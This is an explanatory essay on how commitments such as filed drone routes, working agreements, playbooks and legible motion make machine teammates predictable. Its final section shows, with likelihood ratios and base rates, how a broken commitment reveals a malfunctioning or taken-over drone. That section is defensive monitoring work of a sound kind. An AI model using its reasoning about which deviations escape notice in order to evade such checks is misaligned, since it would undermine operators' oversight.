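# Commitment in human-machine teams: how fixing behaviour in advance aids prediction and exposes faults

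## What does it mean for a machine teammate to commit?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines whose work depends on each other's actions. In such a team, a commitment is a settled course of action, or a limit on action, that a member will keep to unless a stated condition releases it. People who work together make commitments constantly, and much of what looks like smooth teamwork is people doing what they said they would do.

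Commitment means different things in different fields. Philosophers of action mostly mean a decision that a single agent treats as settled. Computer scientists who study multiagent systems (groups of independent programs or robots that must interact) mean a relation in which one party owes another something. Engineers often mean a restriction that the machine cannot break. Any of these can make a machine easier to work with, but they keep it to a course of action in different ways.

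For example, a drone that inspects power lines might file its route with a human operator before each flight. The operator relies on that route when sending out repair crews and keeping other aircraft clear.

### When is a machine a teammate?

The drone may be a teammate or just a tool with a flight plan, and research on human-AI teams doesn't settle which. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts the teams in 53 experimental papers into five quite different types. In one study, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide whom to let into a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI photographed targets from an aircraft. Both studies called these groups human-AI teams, and Hughes and Habli found the existing definitions too abstract to tell a teammate from a tool.

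In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee sets a fairly low bar for an AI system to be a team member: it need only take on roles and responsibilities and be able to function interdependently. The committee does not take the word "teammate" to imply that the system is like a human or that humans give up control. A person with a working animal may be a better comparison than two people.

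*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al.), which presents a method for designing robots that work with people, uses a guide dog to show how one dependence creates another. A blind person needs the dog to navigate. Once the dog is guiding, the person also needs some way to control where it goes. Similarly, the drone's operator relies on the drone because she can't see the insulators from her desk, and that reliance means she needs to know where it will be.

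*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether a machine becomes a teammate when people can observe, predict and direct it. The label matters little for commitment, because if the drone flies somewhere else, the crews are in the wrong place whether or not it is called a teammate.

### Intentions as settled plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an agent has reason to decide some things in advance, instead of waiting to see what looks best at the time, because thinking takes time and the world changes while the agent thinks. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Their basic observation is that a rational agent is committed to doing what she plans, and that this commitment saves her effort.

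Suppose an agent plans to attend a meeting. The plan gives her a specific problem to solve, which is how to get there on time. It also lets her ignore options that would make her miss the meeting and take her attendance for granted when she plans the rest of the day. Her plans can be incomplete at first. She can decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take to the shop and which credit card to use, as long as she settles those details before she needs them.

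In the 1988 design, one component generates ways of completing the plans the agent already has, and another generates new options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter removes proposals of either kind that clash with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter has to use much less computation than full deliberation, or it would save nothing.

Plans made on incomplete information will sometimes be wrong, so Bratman and colleagues add an override, which lists the kinds of problem or opportunity serious enough to reopen a plan even when the filter would have blocked them. An override that is too sensitive makes the agent reconsider at every surprise, which defeats the purpose of planning, while one that is not sensitive enough makes her miss things that matter. They also describe a case in which the agent keeps to a worse plan because a better option,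 which she would have chosen had she considered it, conflicts with the plan but doesn't trigger the override. Any agent that doesn't consider every option runs this risk, and the designer can only choose how much of it to accept. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) makes the same feature central to its formal theory, in which the conditions for dropping a goal specify how the agent is committed to it.

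All this could happen inside the drone without the operator knowing. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman writes that plans help organise lives socially as well as over time, but an intention alone gives nobody else a claim on the agent. If the drone's software drops the northern leg of the flight because a better option has turned up, it has revised a plan and wronged no one. Some early AI planners were even designed to avoid commitment. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh recalls the "least-commitment" planning of the 1970s, in which a planner kept as many options open as it could for as long as it could. That policy works well for an agent working alone but would be maddening in a colleague.

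### Commitments as debts

Singh calls the private kind of commitment psychological and sets against it a social kind, which one agent has towards another. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote it as C(x, y, G, p). Here x is the debtor, who owes something; y is the creditor, to whom x owes it; p is the condition that x has to bring about; and G is the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes between them. His later essay uses a form that makes the conditions explicit:

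C(debtor, creditor, condition, action)

C(Alessia, Bob, pay, goods) means that if Bob pays, Alessia will send him the goods. Once Bob has paid, the commitment is "detached", meaning Alessia now owes the goods outright. She discharges it when she sends them. A commitment that is detached but never discharged is violated. Similarly, C(drone, operator, clearance, northern route) means that if the operator clears the flight, the drone will fly the northern route.

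Staying on a route doesn't fit this perfectly, because the drone has to do it throughout the flight rather than complete it once. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, introduce a separate kind of commitment for such cases, in which the debtor undertakes to maintain a state of affairs. Singh also separates practical commitments, about what the debtor will bring about, from dialectical ones, about what the debtor claims is true. The filed route is a practical commitment, and a position report sent mid-flight is a dialectical one. A drone could fly the filed route correctly and still report the wrong position.

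A social commitment holds between two parties, who can do things with it that would make no sense for a private plan. The debtor can create or cancel it. The creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to someone else, so that when the operator's shift ends, the drone owes its route to her replacement. A second drone can take over the commitment if the first has to land. Singh (1999) gives the clauses for revoking a commitment as much weight as the conditions for satisfying it. He criticises traditional computer science, including work on distributed databases, for treating commitments as hard-wired and irrevocable.

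Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into this field, agrees with much of this account. Singh credits him with the argument that social relationships don't reduce to anyone's mental attitudes. But Castelfranchi thinks a commitment exists only once the creditor accepts it. Otherwise, he worries, an agent could "commit" to harming someone, and a threat would count as a commitment. Singh thinks the debtor's word is enough. A shop's offer stands while the customer says nothing, and the customer can take it up later without having first accepted it. If acceptance were necessary, there would be no good way to describe the period before the customer responds, when the shop is already bound to honour the offer if the customer says yes. A creditor who receives a threat can ignore the unwelcome commitment or release the debtor from it.

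Suppose the drone has filed its route but the operator hasn't read it. On Singh's view the drone is already committed to her to fly that route, while on Castelfranchi's it isn't yet. Singh's rule seems better for checking conduct, because the flight can be compared with the filed route whether or not anyone opened the filing. It is less useful for planning, because an operator who hasn't read the route can't arrange her crews around it. Some form of acknowledgement is worth having for that reason alone.

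### A forecast, a promise and a lock

Now let the drone reach a pylon where the line forks, and compare three things that might be true of it.

"It will probably go north" is a forecast, perhaps from someone who has watched earlier flights. It doesn't commit the drone to going north, so if the drone goes south, the forecaster was wrong. The drone's habits may reflect a plan in Bratman's sense, which would make the forecast more reliable, but the drone can drop that plan without being accountable to anyone.

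If the statement "It will go north" is filed with a drone's operator, it is a promise, and the drone is held to it by the operator's entitlement to complain, demand an explanation or impose a penalty. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) draws on a philosophical distinction between descriptive and normative expectations. Someone whose friend always orders a beer has a descriptive expectation, and will be surprised if the friend doesn't order one but won't hold it against her. Someone who expects a friend to give up his seat to an older person on the subway has a normative expectation, and will feel entitled to reproach him if he stays put. A forecast that the drone will go north supports only a descriptive expectation.

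"It can only go north" describes a lock, such as a boundary in the flight software that rejects any southward command. The mechanism prevents the drone from going south, whether or not anyone is entitled to expect that. If the drone turns south anyway, the lock is broken or never worked.

Singh doubts that mechanisms for preventing bad behaviour belong in a theory of commitment. He calls such prevention "regimentation", a term from Jones and Sergot, and contrasts it with regulation, which leaves agents able to misbehave but attaches consequences when they do. He argues that where regimentation works, there is no need to model commitments. He objects to it as a general method because he is interested in open systems, in which different parties build and run the agents and no single engineer controls them all.

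That objection has less force when the drone's owner also controls its software, and a lock may then be easy to add and sensible. But a lock rarely fixes the drone's behaviour as fully as the crews need. If it rules out the south, the drone can still take any path through the north, at any height and in any order. In practice the operator will want both a lock to exclude what must never happen and a filed route to specify what the drone will do within those limits.

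*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes a small game that shows how a binding commitment can help the other party. A robot first commits to one of two courses of action or passes, and a human then presses one of two buttons or passes. The robot's objective is the human's power to achieve a wide range of goals. If it expects the human to be rational enough to use the information, it makes one of the two commitments, because the human then knows which button leads to what they want. Either commitment provides this benefit, since both settle the robot's behaviour before the human has to act. The mathematics assumes that the robot can bind itself, so the example leaves open whether a promise it could break would help as much.

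### The basic compact

A commitment to a route is part of a wider understanding that the parties are working together. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues called this understanding the "basic compact" in 2004. It is an often tacit agreement to support coordination, work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns. It usually requires someone to relax a short-term aim of their own for the sake of the team. The parties must keep renewing the agreement, and anyone who intends to drop out must signal it. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others that she will no longer drive as they expect.

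The compact requires more than keeping one's word. Suppose the drone's camera fails halfway along the line, and the drone flies the rest of the filed route without reporting the fault. It has kept its commitment about the route but left the rest of the line uninspected. Klein and colleagues thought no machine then in use or expected soon could enter fully into such a compact. They hoped for restricted versions, in which machines could be team members in roughly the way a young child or a novice can.

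On their account, joint activity also requires the parties to be able to predict and redirect each other and to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* repeats these as general requirements for teams of people and automation. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had named only two characteristics, observability and directability. They counted prediction as part of observability, which meant that users should see both what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Johnson et al. make predictability a third characteristic, separate from observability.

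- Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to others.
- Predictability means acting predictably enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means being able to direct others' behaviour and to take direction from them.

All three apply in both directions, so the drone should also be able to interpret the operator's signals. Johnson et al. want designers to provide enough of each to support the ways the parties depend on each other, rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as bad as too little.

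A filed route mostly serves predictability. It also helps with observability, because the operator learns more from the drone's position on a map when she knows where it should be. The debtor-creditor account mostly reconciles commitment with directability, though a teammate that others can redirect at any moment may not seem to have settled much. The operator is the creditor, so she can release the drone from the northern route and assign it another without the drone breaking its commitment. The commitment rules out the drone changing course on its own. A lock is less flexible, and an operator who can't lift it gains predictability but loses the ability to redirect the drone.

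Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, applies Bratman's account of shared activity to people working with machines. Bratman requires commitment to the joint activity, responsiveness to the other's intentions and actions, and readiness to help. When partners fit their plans together beforehand and then do their parts without further contact, he calls it "prepackaged cooperation". A drone that files its route and then flies it without communicating is cooperating in this way. This falls short of full collaboration by Bratman's standard, though it may be all that anyone wants for inspecting a power line.

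### What a robot needs in order to manage commitments

Fernandez Castro and colleagues discuss what must happen after partners agree on the plan. They begin with two views of what commitments do. On the functional view, commitments reduce uncertainty about whether a partner wants to take part, how the two will proceed, or whether both know that they agree. On the normative view, commitments create obligations, and the other party may demand that they be met. The two views are compatible, and each suggests an ability that a robot needs.

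One example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005. Its software registered the robot's commitment once the robot had decided to do the task, and the visitor's once the visitor had agreed. But it used these commitments mostly at the start and little along the way. Its builders noticed that visitors lost interest unless the robot kept showing that it knew where they were.

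The proposal concerns the walk itself, in which the visitor's part is to follow. The robot has to make that expectation plain and check that the visitor is still there. The robot's part is to match the visitor's pace. It should let the visitor know that it can, perhaps by offering to go faster, and keep showing that it is still engaged. If the visitor stops following, the robot should visibly react by halting and looking back, then go over and ask whether everything is all right. If the robot walks too fast and the visitor shouts "Wait for me!", it needs to recognise the complaint, apologise and slow down. A later version might work out why the visitor has stopped, so that it can wait if the visitor has met a friend or help if something is in the way.

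Fernandez Castro and colleagues had not built any of this when they wrote, so their design argument is untested. Their useful claim is that managing a commitment is a separate skill from carrying out the task. A drone could fly very well and still be bad at noticing that its operator has lost track of it.

### Must the machine have intentions?

One might object that a drone can't commit to anything, because committing requires meaning what one says. Castelfranchi leans this way, since he ties commitment closely to patterns of belief, goal and intention. Fernandez Castro and colleagues also include some psychology in their working definition. For them, a commitment exists when one agent has given an assurance, the other has formed an expectation as a result, and both know this.

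Singh replies that ordinary commitments can exist without the matching mental states. An airline that sells 120 tickets for an aircraft with 100 seats has a commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. A trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport and then forgets, or has an emergency, has violated his commitment, and everyone can see this without asking what he believed. If commitment were defined by mental states, even this simple judgement would be hard to make. It would be harder still with machines from different makers, whose internal states cannot be inspected.

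He has a more technical argument against definitions that rest on mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Agents generally can't reach such a belief by exchanging messages that may take any length of time to arrive. If commitment required full mutual belief, a drone on an unreliable radio link could hardly ever commit, yet filing a route with an operator is a workable arrangement.

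Singh seems right about what makes a commitment exist. He concedes, though, that a commitment is more likely to be effective when the debtor also has the corresponding goal and is competent to pursue it. This matters to an operator deciding how far to rely on the drone, and Bratman's account is useful again here. The 1988 design treats intentions as stored plans that filter options and resist reconsideration. We can give a machine such plans without settling whether it has a mind, and in a drone they tend to keep it on the filed route.

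The entitlement is harder to explain. A penalty or a loss of reputation gives a person or an airline a reason to keep a commitment, but it is far from clear that it would give a drone one. Fernandez Castro (2019), in *The Credibility Problem in Human-Robot Interaction*, sees a related gap on the human side, where the social emotions and concern for reputation that help people keep their commitments to each other are missing in dealings with robots. Singh's framework allows a partial answer, because one agent can be made up of several, as a corporation is. The debtor can then be the drone together with the company that runs it. The drone supplies the reliable conduct, and the operator can hold the company to account when the drone turns south.

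## How does a commitment make a teammate predictable?

A commitment makes the drone easier to predict by narrowing what it might do. Before the drone files a route, it could inspect the line in many ways. Filing a route rules out most of them, so once the operator has read the filing, she can send out her crews without planning for the routes it excludes.

### Counting what a commitment removes

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

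H = −Σ p log₂ p

When all N possibilities are equally likely, this equals log₂ N. If N is a power of two, that is also the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one.

If a drone could take any of 16 equally likely routes, its operator faces log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. If the drone commits to taking one of two of those routes, each equally likely, her uncertainty falls by 3 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. But the drone gives up the other 14 routes, one of which might have been the best on the day.

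A commitment that removes more bits of uncertainty isn't always more useful. Say the operator only needs to know whether the drone will pass pylon 30, where a crew has to climb, and 8 of the 16 routes pass it. The chance that it will is even. If the commitment leaves two routes and only one passes pylon 30, the chance is still even, so removing 3 bits of uncertainty hasn't helped the crew. A promise to stay away from pylon 30 would remove only 1 bit, but it would give the operator all the information she needs and leave the drone much freer, with eight routes still open. It therefore makes sense to choose a commitment by starting from what the other members of the team have to decide.

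### Known, understood and believed

The entropy in this example measures the operator's uncertainty about the drone's route. If she hasn't opened the filing, she still has 16 possible routes to consider and 4 bits of uncertainty, however firmly the drone is committed to one of them.

She also has to believe the commitment. Suppose she gives the drone a 90% chance of keeping to its two routes and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 14. Her uncertainty is then about 1.75 bits. If she gives it only a 50% chance, her uncertainty rises to about 3.4 bits, and most of the benefit is lost. The same commitment can therefore reduce her uncertainty much less when the drone has a poor record.

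Misunderstanding the filing is worse for the operator than remaining unsure. If she mistakes the two routes for a different pair, her uncertainty still drops to 1 bit, because entropy measures how unsure she is, not whether she is right. She will then send a crew to the wrong place with some confidence.

A machine can be consistent and still be hard to predict. Blaha and Morris (2023), in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, discuss a survey in which more than 1,100 users of smart technology rated 116 characteristics of a good teammate. Responding the same way under the same conditions fell under reliability. Predictability was a separate factor, dominated by the statements that the user can predict what the teammate does and that its intentions are clear before it acts. A trained classifier can easily be reliable in this sense without being predictable. Blaha and Morris cite a 2019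 laboratory study by Bos and colleagues, in which people who had spent a session with a high-performing image classifier predicted its behaviour correctly only 73% of the time on average.

A declared route has an advantage over an explanation of how a drone works, because the operator can predict where the drone will be from a map and a time, without understanding its planning software. But an announced route also helps anyone who wants to interfere with the drone, and an operator who can rely on the route may stop checking the drone.

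### Agreeing in advance who does what

Two airline pilots who have never met can quickly form a crew and fly a complicated aircraft together. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues attribute this to the pilots' training in the same standard procedures, which gives each a reasonable idea of what the other will do.

The equivalent for people and machines is a working agreement, a set of goals, procedures and divided responsibilities that people specify before the work starts and can bring into force quickly. It assigns responsibility for an action to the machine or a particular person, depending on the situation and any conditions attached. For example, the drone might be authorised to follow its route alone unless it detects a possible hazard, in which case it alerts the operator, who decides whether to proceed.

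Under a conditional agreement of this kind, the operator knows what the drone will do if a hazard turns up, although she can't know in advance whether one will. Her remaining uncertainty is about the weather and the state of the line, which she may be well placed to judge.

A conditional commitment makes a teammate predictable only if both parties can tell which condition holds. Shively and colleagues consider an agreement that moves tasks from a pilot to the automation when the pilot is overloaded. If the automation senses the overload, the pilot may not realise that it has taken over a task, and an alert could distract her when she is already overloaded. They suggest that the pilot could trigger the change instead, by voice or with a button or dial. Pressing a button is cruder than automatic sensing but seems better for predictability, because the pilot then knows which rule applies.

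An agreement can also limit how often the machine reopens a plan. Software that continuously recalculates an aircraft's path could propose a new one every time the wind shifts slightly. Shively and colleagues would either set a threshold, so that the automation proposes a change only when the difference in risk or cost is large enough, or let it make small deviations without the pilot's approval. The threshold works much like the override in Bratman's design for an agent, except that the pilot knows where it is set. Allowing small deviations interrupts the pilot less often but restores a little of the uncertainty that the plan removed.

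An agreement written in advance can't cover every action, so airline crews use a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". One pilot states an intended action, such as a right turn while taxiing. The other checks that it fits the crew's goal, and both then watch the result. The announcement is a commitment made only seconds ahead, and because the other pilot has to respond, it also addresses the problem of the filing that nobody read.

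Shively and colleagues base their argument on the similarity between machines and human crew members, and they don't test a working agreement against an alternative. The similarity is closest for the division of tasks and weaker for the parts of crew training that rely on people reading each other's moods and habits.

### Calling a play

A play is a prepared course of action that an operator can start with a short command, as in team sports. The National Academies place this "playbook" control between programming every parameter of a task and giving the machine only a high-level goal. The behaviours are preset but adaptable. HFM-247, a NATO research group on human-autonomy teaming, discussed the idea. In *Tech Activity Update US (NASA) HAT-MAPP*, a presentation to the group, Shively (2017) showed a model in which a play contains its goals, the risks to achieving them and ways to mitigate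 those risks.

For the drone, a "storm check" play might start at the substation, cover the northern leg first, photograph every insulator and bring the drone home if the wind passes a set speed. The operator can study the play in advance. When a storm comes, she says those two words, the drone runs the play, and she knows what to expect. If the playbook holds 16 equally likely plays, naming one removes all 4 bits of uncertainty about which will run. The command can be this short because the operator and the drone already have the details of each play.

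Plays also suit an operator who wants to stay in charge, since she chooses the commitment herself. But she can't fully predict a play that adapts. If "storm check" lets the drone go round obstacles, she may not know which side it will pass them on. Someone may also have edited the play since she last read it, in which case the same name will start a different flight.

### Motion that people expect, and motion that reveals a goal

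Agreements and plays help less when a robot's arm is already moving across a table and the person beside it needs to know which of two cups it is reaching for. The movement may be all the information the person has. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

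Moving as people expect can conflict with showing the goal early. If two cups stand close together and a robot is reaching for the right-hand one, a person who knows this expects its hand to move straight there. To someone who doesn't know, the straight path looks at first much like a reach for the left-hand cup. An exaggerated swing to the right shows the goal early, but it isn't the path the first person expects.

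Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned both ideas into formulas. They assume that an observer expects the robot to be efficient, and they write C for the cost of a path (here C has nothing to do with the notation for commitments). In their main example the cost is half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement, which favours smooth and direct paths. A path's predictability is then

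Predictability(path) = exp(−C[path])

so the cheapest path is the most predictable, and the score falls off exponentially as the cost rises.

For legibility, they model the observer as weighing up each possible goal G while the robot moves from its start S to its current position Q:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to goal G, and P(G) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the observer considers, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the goals seemed equally likely at first, the comparison depends on how much progress the robot has made towards each.

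Suppose, for simplicity, that the cost is distance. A hand moving straight towards the right-hand cup has come 2 units closer to it and 1.5 units closer to the left-hand one. The difference is 0.5, so the odds in favour of the right-hand cup are exp(0.5), or about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. Now suppose the hand has instead swung outwards, and has come 1.8 units closer to the right-hand cup and 0.8 units closer to the left-hand one. The difference is now 1, so the probability rises to 73%, even though the hand has made less progress towards the right-hand cup.

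The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, with G* as the robot's true goal:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start of the movement because the observer still has time to act on an early clue. For a movement that ends at time T, for instance, the weight could be T − t.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. One group imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the actual path matched it. The path designed to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. Another group stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible path averaged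 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, against about 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of path accounting for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

The predictability result held clearly for the point. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the result for the human as support, although their printed p-value of 0.28 would not normally be significant and may be a misprint. The result failed for HERB, as people found its exaggerated path at least as predictable as the straight one. In a follow-up, five people gave five different descriptions of how they thought HERB would reach. One expected its large hand to knock over the other object unless it came round from the side, while another thought it would move one joint at a time.

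Planning motion to match expectations seems seriously limited, because the robot has to know what the particular observer expects. Declaring the route in advance avoids this problem by telling the observer what to expect. But that takes time and a way to communicate, which someone working next to a moving arm may not have.

#### How far a robot should exaggerate

In some cases, the legibility formula on its own gives ever higher scores to larger exaggerations, so the path can become arbitrarily strange. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost at a limit, β, which confines the exaggeration to what they call a trust region. They tested seven paths for the point robot, from the fully predictable one up to β = 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility was highest at β = 40. It stopped rising after that, though they had expected it to fall.

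People who saw the most exaggerated path tended to answer either almost immediately or at the very end, a split that the score did not show. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement and then named the goal. Their confidence, counted against them when they were wrong, was higher at β = 40 than for either the straight path or the most extreme one. People who saw the extreme path were also much more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. Departing from the expected path therefore helps an observer read the robot's purpose only up to a point, beyond which the observer begins to doubt that the robot has that purpose.

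Exaggerated motion can also be unsafe. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a simulated scene, the legible path went closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, to distinguish the two goals. A drone working around live power lines shouldn't signal its destination that way, and it doesn't have to if it can file the destination instead.

#### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one it was reaching for and gather the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable motion, legible motion and functional motion, which only had to reach the cup and avoid collisions. All the movements took the same time, so any advantage had to come from the path.

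People found predictable motion significantly easier to work with than functional motion, and the collaboration felt more fluent. Legible motion did better still. This fits the task, because the person didn't know the goal, and predictable motion is of limited use when it matches expectations only once the goal is known. One participant working with functional motion leaned back and waited, while another working with legible motion had already started on the ingredients by the same point in the movement.

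The comparison with functional motion probably makes predictable motion look better than it would in ordinary use, because Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths and chose the least legible to highlight cases where such motion misleads people. The comparison between predictable and legible motion doesn't have this problem. If anything, a practice round with predictable motion gave that condition a slight advantage.

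People said they had expected whichever motion was easier to coordinate with, so they rated legible motion as predictable too. In a follow-up where nobody had to infer the robot's goal, this effect disappeared and people rated the predictable motion as more predictable. A questionnaire about a teammate's predictability may therefore partly measure how well the work went.

### When the software changes

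Operators learn much of what they know about a machine by working with it, and an update can suddenly make that knowledge out of date. Blaha and Morris note that a learning system should in principle be predictable when it isn't being trained, because many algorithms then give the same output for the same input, but retraining may change those outputs. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make a model more accurate and still make the team perform worse.

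Suppose the drone's software judges whether insulators are cracked. Out of 100 insulators, the old version gets 90 right, and all ten of its mistakes are on insulators photographed in fog. The operator has noticed this, so she checks the foggy pictures herself and accepts the software's judgement on the rest. If she judges the foggy ones correctly, the team gets all 100 right.

The new version judges 95 insulators correctly, five more than the old one. It makes no mistakes on foggy pictures but makes five on clear ones, which the old version always judged correctly. The operator still checks the foggy pictures and accepts the software's judgement on the rest, so the team now gets 95 right, five fewer than before.

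One way to measure an update's compatibility is to calculate the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 85 out of 90, or 94%, and the other five are all cases the operator had learned not to check. Bansal and colleagues proposed penalising such new mistakes during training, which can reduce accuracy somewhat but makes the update easier for people to keep working with. Blaha and Morris suggest that a system could signal how it has changed from one round of training to the next. That would help if the operator could use the signal to work out which answers she now needs to check, but she couldn't do so from a notice that overall accuracy has risen to 95%.

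An explicit commitment can survive a software update better than a learned expectation can. If the drone has committed to staying away from pylon 30, the makers of the new software can carry that commitment over and test whether the drone keeps it. The operator's learned rule about fog may not be written down anywhere, so nobody would know to preserve it.

### Do more predictable machines make better teams?

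People say they want predictable teammates, but *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports that little empirical work has examined how an agent's predictability affects a team's outcomes, and that most studies of people's preferences for predictability rely on surveys.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI agent in a fast-paced surveillance and reconnaissance task. Some read documentation about the agent first, some trained alongside it, and the rest had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated team strategies sooner than the unprepared group, and the people who had read the documentation did so first. The most valuable information was about how the agent made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the person.

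However, the documentation also made people cautious, which kept them from scoring highly. Reading about the agent's weaknesses might have caused this caution, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured training and some time to explore.

The experiment varied what people knew about the agent, so it is more relevant to whether people know and understand a commitment than to whether a machine should restrict itself. It suggests that a team can plan faster and still be too cautious. For example, an operator who knows exactly where the drone will be might keep her crews much further away than necessary.

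The tea study comes closer to a direct test, because the robot fetched the same cups in the same time and only its path varied. But it involved only 18 people, and the task was chosen because coordination depended on people reading the robot's movements. A comparable test of commitment would use one drone with the same flying skill throughout, vary only whether it filed a route and kept to it, and count how many repairs the crews finished. It would also have to count the better routes the drone gave up as a disadvantage of commitment.

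## How can a broken commitment reveal a malfunction or a takeover?

When a drone leaves its filed route, its operator has reason to suspect that something is wrong. The more often drones leave their routes when nothing is wrong, the weaker that reason is.

Call a drone sound if it works as intended and its owner controls it, and unsound if it has malfunctioned or someone else has taken it over. The likelihood ratio (LR) of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the drone is unsound:

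LR = P(observation | unsound) / P(observation | sound)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

odds that the drone is unsound, after the observation = odds before × LR

Suppose first that the drone has made no commitment and can take any of 16 routes. If sound and unsound drones both choose each route with equal probability, that probability is 1/16 in either case and the likelihood ratio is 1, so an operator who sees the drone heading south learns nothing about its condition.

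Now suppose the drone commits to the northern route. It is unsound on 1% of flights, and it leaves its route 2% of the time when sound and 60% of the time when unsound. (These figures, like the other drone figures below, are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio of a deviation is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, so a deviation raises the odds that the drone is unsound from 1 to 99 to 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%.

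Counting flights gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 flights, 100 have an unsound drone, and 60 of those leave the route. The other 9,900 have a sound drone, and 198 of those leave the route. An unsound drone is therefore responsible for 60 of the 258 deviations.

Seeing a drone on the southern route is now evidence that it is unsound. Because of the commitment, sound drones now rarely fly there, while an unsound drone may wander just as it would have before.

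A drone that keeps to its route provides much weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, which lowers the probability of trouble only from 1% to about 0.4%. The operator was already fairly confident that the drone was sound, and 40 of the 100 unsound drones also fly the northern route.

### Why most deviations may be innocent

Even with a likelihood ratio of 30, more than three-quarters of the deviations come from sound drones, because there are so many more of them. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 0.1% of flights had an unsound drone, about 3% of deviations would come from unsound drones, and if 10% did, about 77% would. An operator therefore needs to know roughly how often her drones go wrong to interpret a deviation properly, even if she knows the route well.

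Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the same problem for computer security. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 innocent events, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. If the first detector caught only 70% of intrusions, about 58% of its alarms would still be real.

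The drone's operator has an advantage because trouble affects 1 flight in 100 rather than 1 event in 50,000. But she could easily lose it by checking more often. Software that checks the drone's position every second makes 1,800 checks in a half-hour flight, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would produce an average of nearly two false alarms per flight.

Waiting for a second alarm helps most if the two alarms are independent. Two independent deviations would have a combined likelihood ratio of 30 × 30 = 900, enough to raise the probability of trouble from 1% to about 90%. Successive readings are rarely independent, however. If a steady wind has pushed the drone off its route, the drone will probably still be off its route a second later, and the second reading adds almost nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative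 to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all, though the wait would have to be short for a drone near live power lines.

Even a low probability of trouble can justify a response. If a needless response does harm F and ignoring real trouble does harm M, responding makes sense when the probability of trouble is above F / (F + M). Suppose ignoring a fault is 20 times as harmful as landing a sound drone. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%, so a deviation that means trouble 23% of the time justifies a landing. Asking the drone for a status report takes almost no effort, so the operator could do that after every deviation.

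Axelsson worried that this calculation leaves out the security officer. He thought an officer who had to deal with mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, though he noted that nobody had tested this in computer security.

### Announcing a change first

Drones that are working properly often have good reasons to leave a route, such as a storm or a new crane. If they announce most of these changes before making them, an unannounced deviation is a much stronger sign of a malfunction or takeover.

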